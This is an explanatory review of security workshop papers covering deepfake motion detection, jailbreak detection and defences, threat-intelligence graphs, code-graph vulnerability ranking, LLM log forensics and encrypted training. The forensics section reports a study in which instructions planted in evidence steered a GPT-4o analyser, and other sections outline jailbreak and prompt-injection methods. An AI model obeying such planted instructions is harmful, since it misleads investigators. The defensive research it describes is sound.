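### Detecting animated people and tracing the software

Character animation software takes a photograph of a person and a series of body poses, often from someone else's video, and generates a video of the person making those movements. The workshop paper by Fazhong Liu and four colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University is about detecting such videos and working out which model made them.

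Their method uses spatio-temporal attention. Attention lets a neural network calculate how much weight to give each part of its input. Spatial attention compares regions within a frame, and can give more weight to the edge of a moving arm than to a plain wall. Temporal attention compares frames, and can pick out a sleeve whose pattern changes as the arm swings. A classifier then uses the weighted information to decide whether the video is real. To identify which model generated a fake video, the classifier needs training examples from every model it might have to recognise.

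*Generation model attribution of face swapped Deepfake videos* (Jia, 2021) had already used spatial and temporal attention on ten frames per video to tell five face-swapping models apart, with an accuracy of over 70%, compared with about 20% for guessing. Whole-body animation is harder to detect in some ways, because there is no join between a new face and an old head.

The same five authors later published a much larger study of the problem, *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026). They collected 1,363 real videos and made 30,122 artificial ones with six models. Many of the movements came from TikTok dances. The threat model is an attacker with little expertise who uses off-the-shelf software to put a victim's likeness into a misleading video.

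They found that the models leave traces where they have to generate something the photograph doesn't show. For example, when a person photographed from the front turns, the model has to fill in what was hidden. This produces unusually fine detail around the body's outline and wherever there is a lot of movement. The exact pattern depends on the model's design, so it can serve as a fingerprint.

One part of their detector, MoDA, analyses the picture content of each video, and the other filters out the broad shapes and keeps the fine detail. MoDA then combines the two, using attention to give more weight to areas such as the edges of moving limbs. The combination was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than picture content alone and 6.5 points more accurate than fine detail alone.

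| Test | MoDA's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real or artificial, on familiar kinds of data | 94.8% |
| Real or artificial, across datasets | 89.1% |
| Naming the model | 91.5% |
| 200 clips from two commercial services absent from the training data | 81.9% |
| 1,200 artificial clips from YouTube, TikTok and X | 78.1% |

The last figure is the closest to everyday use, and it means that MoDA missed more than a fifth of the artificial clips. It may miss even more in practice, because Liu and colleagues found the clips through hashtags such as #AI-Generated and kept those that people could confidently identify as artificial, which probably left out the most convincing ones. Older detectors' accuracies were still more than 25 points lower than MoDA's on both sets of unfamiliar clips.

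False alarms also matter, because a platform has far more real videos than artificial ones. A test set containing only artificial clips cannot show how often the detector flags a real video as artificial. Liu and colleagues expect some new models to escape detection until someone collects labelled examples and retrains MoDA.

### Recognising jailbreaks by their wording

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. Screening prompts for dangerous subjects is a crude defence, since a nurse and someone planning a poisoning may ask about the same drug. In *Prompter Says*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of a jailbreak in sentence structure and phrasing.

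Detecting jailbreaks by their wording can work because many of them try to change how the model behaves as well as ask for something, and this often affects the wording. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, found that role-play and prompts that refer to themselves were useful signs. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognise jailbreaks, and it did better than general-purpose moderation systems.

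None of these signs is harmful in itself. People who write fiction or play games with a chatbot often use role-play, so a detector that relies on it will flag some of them. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts. Among 100,000 prompts, it would flag 95 jailbreaks and 999 other prompts, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

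New kinds of jailbreak are another difficulty. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes did well on the kinds of attack they had trained on, but their performance on other kinds varied by attack family. A high score on familiar jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on new ones, and this probably also applies to detectors that use only wording.

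### Defences at three stages

Xiao's keynote covered jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or an email. According to the abstract on ACM's site, Xiao discussed defences at the alignment, inference and system stages. The talk also covered automated red-teaming, in which software generates the test attacks.

Alignment happens during training, when developers reward a model for refusing harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones. Users do not have to install anything, but training examples cannot cover every request.

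Defences at the inference stage operate while the model is in use. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, divides those that work on the prompt into three groups. Detection looks for suspicious prompts. Perturbation makes small changes to a prompt before the model answers it, to try to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. System-prompt safeguards add standing instructions from the developer. All three can work without access to the model's weights, so a company can use them with a model it rents.

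Some detectors measure perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. Attacks that contain strings of gibberish have high perplexity and are fairly easy to spot, but a jailbreak in fluent English may have ordinary perplexity. Perturbation can reduce accuracy somewhat for honest users, though probably less than in PromptRobust, which searched for harmful changes.

System-stage defences limit the damage when the other two fail. For example, a developer can stop an assistant that reads incoming email from sending email, or require the user to approve each message it sends. Such restrictions are particularly useful against prompt injection, because a filter that checks only what the user types does not check instructions hidden in an email. However, an assistant that needs approval for every message saves its user less time.

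## Systems for threat intelligence, vulnerabilities, forensics and encrypted training

The other four papers at the workshop are about tools. ThreatKG collects published reports of cyberattacks and turns them into a searchable database, and CryptoTrain lets people train a model on a server that cannot read their data. Both systems were built and evaluated. The forensics paper describes a procedure for investigating attacks on applications that use language models, which the researchers tried on a small application of their own. The word "Toward" in the title of the code graph paper suggests that its model for managing software flaws is still a goal.

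### ThreatKG: turning reports into a knowledge graph

Security companies and independent researchers publish many reports on attacks. Most tools that gather this information collect only simple clues that attackers can easily change, such as the address of an attacker's server or the name of a malicious file. The steps of an attack are harder to change, but reports describe them in prose. *ThreatKG* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is a system of about 26,000 lines of code that extracts this information automatically and stores it in a knowledge graph, a database of things (nodes) and the relations between them (edges).

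One of their examples is an article about a hacking group called CozyDuke on Securelist, a security blog. ThreatKG processes such an article in six steps:

1. A crawler, a program that visits websites on a schedule, downloads the article. Another program joins its pages into one file.
2. A parser written for that website separates the title, author and text and puts them into a standard format.
3. A classifier discards advertisements and other articles that are not about threats.
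4. Fixed patterns pick out file names, in this case "Office Monkeys (Short Flash Movie).exe" and "player.exe". The dots and spaces in such names confuse language software, so ThreatKG temporarily replaces them with an ordinary word such as "FILE". A neural network then finds names that follow no pattern, such as CozyDuke.
5. Grammatical analysis finds that the first file *launches* the second. No verb connects CozyDuke to the first file, so another neural network infers from the sentence that the group *uses* it.
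6. ThreatKG adds all this to the graph and merges duplicates. "ZQuest" and "Z-Quest" are the same program, but "Petya" and "NotPetya" are not, so it also checks that the two entries have no conflicting attributes and run on similar systems.

An analyst can then browse the graph or type a question, such as which techniques two hacking groups have in common.

The paper lists 41 sources with 153,665 reports in total, about a quarter of them from Symantec's encyclopedia of threats. ThreatKG processed about 25 reports a minute on one server, so a day's 11 new reports take less than 30 seconds.

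To measure accuracy, Gao and colleagues labelled 141 reports by hand and set aside 16 of them as a test. Since labelling is slow, they also wrote rules that label further training examples automatically. For example, if a catalogue of attackers' methods records that a group uses a certain piece of malware, a rule labels any sentence that mentions both as an example of "use". These extra examples raised the F1 score for relations from 79% to 85%. F1 combines precision, the share of extracted relations that are correct, with recall, the share of real relations that the system finds:

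F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The 85% figure probably overstates how well ThreatKG works. The results for individual test reports show that it found only 72% of the labelled relations, missing 220 of 788. Those errors are consistent with 85% if the test also included nearly 700 pairs labelled "other", to which none of the defined relations applied. ThreatKG also has to recognise names before it can relate them, and Gao and colleagues give no accuracy for that step. Two older tools scored far lower on the same reports, but they were built for narrower tasks.

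The filter in step 3 is lenient. On average, the versions trained for a single website kept 54% of the irrelevant articles from the Securelist blog and 64% of those from the Webroot blog, but discarded less than 4% of the relevant ones. Gao and colleagues prefer keeping irrelevant articles to losing relevant ones, although the irrelevant ones may clutter the graph.

The test reports came from the same seven sources as the training examples. The results therefore show that ThreatKG can extract relations from familiar kinds of report, but not how well it would work on a new source or whether the graph helps anyone stop an attack. Testing whether it does would require a security team to use it in its daily work. Gao and colleagues leave intrusion detection and the search for hidden attackers to future work. The project had some industry involvement early on, as three Microsoft employees co-wrote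 the paper on its predecessor, SecurityKG, *A System for Automated Open-Source Threat Intelligence Gathering and Management* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

More recent graphs by other teams are built from structured records of known vulnerabilities, which avoids many of the errors that come from extracting information from prose. *Construction and Natural Language Querying of a Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes one that uses the same database software as ThreatKG. Another, *VulLink* (2026), has more than 340,000 vulnerabilities and 1.6 million relations, and anyone can check its contents by searching it online or downloading parts of it. However, vulnerability records contain little about how particular groups carried out attacks, which ThreatKG was built to capture.

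### Code graphs for finding and ranking vulnerabilities

Programs can also be represented as graphs. *Source Code Vulnerability Detection* (2024) describes three common types. A syntax tree shows the grammatical structure of the code, a control flow graph shows the order in which its statements can run, and a program dependence graph shows which statements rely on the results of others. A code property graph combines all three.

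Suppose a program at a waterworks receives a message, reads the length stated in it and copies that many bytes into a space that holds 64. A longer message would overwrite whatever is next to that space in memory, and an attacker might use this to take control of the program. The statement that reads the length and the one that copies the message may be in different files, and each may look harmless alone. In a code graph, a path connects them, and a model can search for such paths and detect whether the program checks the length along the way.

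The workshop paper, by Hongying Zhang and colleagues, applies the idea to critical infrastructure. Ranking matters there because installing an update may mean shutting down equipment, so operators cannot fix everything at once. A model could rank a flaw by how likely it is to be real, whether an attacker can reach it from outside and how many other parts depend on the faulty code.

Systems built by other groups give some idea of how well this could work. *Code Graph Model (CGM)* (2025), the closest in name, gives a language model information about the connections between functions and files, but for general software engineering, not security. In *LLMxCPG*, Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) combined code property graphs with language models to detect vulnerabilities. They also published an appendix on the study's materials.

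Lekssays later released codebadger, an open-source tool that lets a language model trace data through a code property graph without writing complicated queries. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) argues that the tool is useful because whole programs are often too long for a model to read at once, and a model given isolated pieces will miss flaws that span several files.

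It is less clear that such a model has to be large. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that a small network designed for graphs did almost as well as large language models. But in the experiments in *Data and Context Matter*, an undated preprint, newer language models trained on code did far better than graph networks. According to the same preprint, many detectors look accurate on standard test data but do poorly in practice, partly because the data covers too few kinds of project and flaw. The choice of test data may explain some of the disagreement.

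Manufacturers often supply the industrial software used in critical infrastructure only as machine code, without the names of functions and variables. Analysts can still build a graph from machine code, but the graph contains fewer clues to the program's purpose. A convincing test would therefore use software from a real plant and count how many serious flaws the model ranked near the top and how many false alarms engineers had to investigate.

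### Investigating attacks on applications that use language models

The programme listed the forensics paper under an earlier title, and ACM published it as *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis* (2024). In it, Maxim Chernyshev and colleagues studied the records an application keeps of its exchanges with a language model.

Suppose a company lets its staff ask questions about a database in plain English. A language model translates each question into SQL, the usual language for database commands, and the application runs the result. Someone could type a request that makes the model write a command to delete a table. The database's log might show the command, but an investigator would also need to know what the person typed, what the model produced and whether similar requests had come before.

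Chernyshev and colleagues propose that applications log every use of the model before any incident occurs. Each entry contains the time, a unique identifier, the user's prompt and the model's output, according to Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*. Chernyshev's team built a web application like the one described above with GPT-3.5 and wrote malicious prompts by hand, some to delete tables and others to get around access restrictions. They then gave the logs to other language models, which had to answer "NORMAL" or "INCIDENT", list the suspicious entries and explain their reasoning.

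The team tested 13 models as investigators. Some could read the whole log at once. Others could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and had to read it in pieces, so an attack spread over several requests might be split between pieces. The team also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They concluded that some of the models were potentially useful, and that temperature and the amount of text a model could read at once both affected the results.

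This is a reasonable first test of the procedure, but the same team designed the application, the attacks and the logs. Like jailbreak detectors, the procedure might miss new kinds of attack or raise too many false alarms.

Attackers may also target the investigating model, because it is a language model and the logs it reads are full of prompts written to manipulate such models. Kim, Kim and Min tested this risk with an evidence analyser based on GPT-4o. It was nearly always right on untouched evidence, but when they planted instructions in the evidence, it gave the answer they wanted in 31.3% of cases. They made innocent evidence look suspicious 54.1% of the time, but made suspicious evidence look innocent only 8.5% of the time. An attacker could therefore distract investigators with false leads more easily than hide. Prompting the analyser to treat evidence as untrusted data lowered the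 overall rate to 0.6%, so the workshop paper's procedure would probably be safer with a similar instruction.

Later work has developed the idea in two directions. One aims for better explanations, which matter if the evidence is to be used in court. *Sample-Efficient LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Web Server Logs with Forensically Explainable Reasoning* (Kneip, Le-Khac and Nguyen-Le, 2026) gave a language model four worked examples that follow a five-step method of investigation. The model had an F1 score of 0.99 on a public collection of web traffic, though that collection dates from 2010 and contains no attacks on language models.

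The other is to look for evidence when nobody set up a log. *LangurTrace* (2025) presents an open-source tool that collects the traces language model applications leave behind, whether the model runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. Yin and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers searched a computer's memory, disk and network traffic for traces of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several AI agents together.

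By February 2025, the workshop paper had 191 downloads, and ACM's library listed no citations. Yin and colleagues discussed it in detail in a survey two months later.

### CryptoTrain: training on encrypted data

A hospital might want to train a diagnostic model on patients' records but lack the computing power or expertise. It could hire a cloud company, but then the company could read the records. *CryptoTrain* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that hides both the data and the model's weights from the company. Its threat model assumes that the company follows the procedure correctly but may try to learn what it can, so it does not cover a company that deliberately returns wrong results.

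Homomorphic encryption makes this possible by letting a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. The owner of the data then decrypts the answer. But each operation adds random noise to the encrypted numbers, and too much noise makes them unreadable. Systems that use only this kind of encryption have to refresh the numbers regularly, which is very slow. Others divide the data between several servers, and the owner has to trust the servers not to share what they have.

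CryptoTrain uses one server and two cryptographic methods. Homomorphic encryption handles the multiplications and additions in each layer of the network. Steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero use oblivious transfer, in which one party picks one of several values held by the other and learns only that value. The other party does not learn which value was picked.

Multiplication is still the bottleneck. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes about seven times as long as multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one, and in training both the data and the weights are encrypted. Xue and colleagues therefore do the slow multiplication in advance with random numbers, or masks. Suppose that the input is 7, the weight is 5 and their masks are 3 and 2:

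1. Before training, the server multiplies the encrypted masks, which gives an encrypted 6.
2. During training, the client sends the encrypted 7 and 5, along with the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 2 = 3, which reveal nothing without the masks.
3. The server calculates (7 × 3) + (5 × 4) + 6 = 47 in encrypted form, using only the faster kind of multiplication, and 4 × 3 = 12 in the open.
4. The client decrypts the 47 and subtracts 12. The result is 35, or 7 × 5.

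The second improvement concerns images. Networks often surround an image with zeros to keep its size the same from layer to layer, and earlier methods performed encrypted multiplications on these zeros. CryptoTrain packs the numbers more tightly, which reduces four multiplications to one in a small example.

Xue and colleagues compared CryptoTrain with two earlier systems, Glyph and KS22, and with CryptoTrain-B, their version without the two improvements. They used images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of small colour images (CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet).

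| Data and network | System | Training, hours | Including preparation, hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | Glyph | 576 | – | 99.23% |
| | CryptoTrain-B | 16.1 | – | 99.23% |
| | CryptoTrain | 7.4 | – | 99.23% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | KS22 | 83.7 | – | 67.64% |
| | CryptoTrain-B | 32.1 | 32.1 | 67.64% |
| | CryptoTrain | 15.7 | 41.7 | 67.64% |
| Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | CryptoTrain-B | 4,351 | 4,351 | 30.82% |
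| | CryptoTrain | 528 | 1,704 | 30.82% |

The paper's headline claim that CryptoTrain is 5.3 times as fast as earlier methods compares its 15.7 hours with KS22's 83.7 hours and excludes preparation time. With preparation included, CryptoTrain is about twice as fast as KS22 and slower than CryptoTrain-B. On Tiny ImageNet, the improvements do reduce the total time, by a factor of 2.6. The comparison with Glyph is uncertain because the paper gives Glyph's training time on MNIST as 576 hours in one place and about eight days (192 hours) in another.

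Some of the other figures are probably estimates. The 4,351 hours for CryptoTrain-B would be six months of continuous computing, and that is almost exactly 25 times the 174 hours that Xue and colleagues report for one pass through the data. On each dataset, every system also has the same accuracy to two decimal places, which would be surprising if the researchers had trained each one separately.

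It is also unclear when a client would benefit. In CryptoTrain, the client decrypts the result of every layer and has the inputs and weights in readable form, so it could turn negative numbers into zeros itself. A laptop could train a network as small as LeNet-5 in minutes. Outsourcing would make sense only for networks so large that encrypting the numbers takes the client much less work than multiplying them. AlexNet, the largest network tested, is tiny compared with language models.

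The client also has to stay connected throughout training, and the masks roughly triple the data exchanged when training LeNet-5. The tests simulated a half-millisecond connection delay, which is typical within one building. A hospital using a distant data centre would have longer delays at every layer. A trial by a hospital or cloud company would show how much these delays matter and whether the service costs less than buying a suitable computer.
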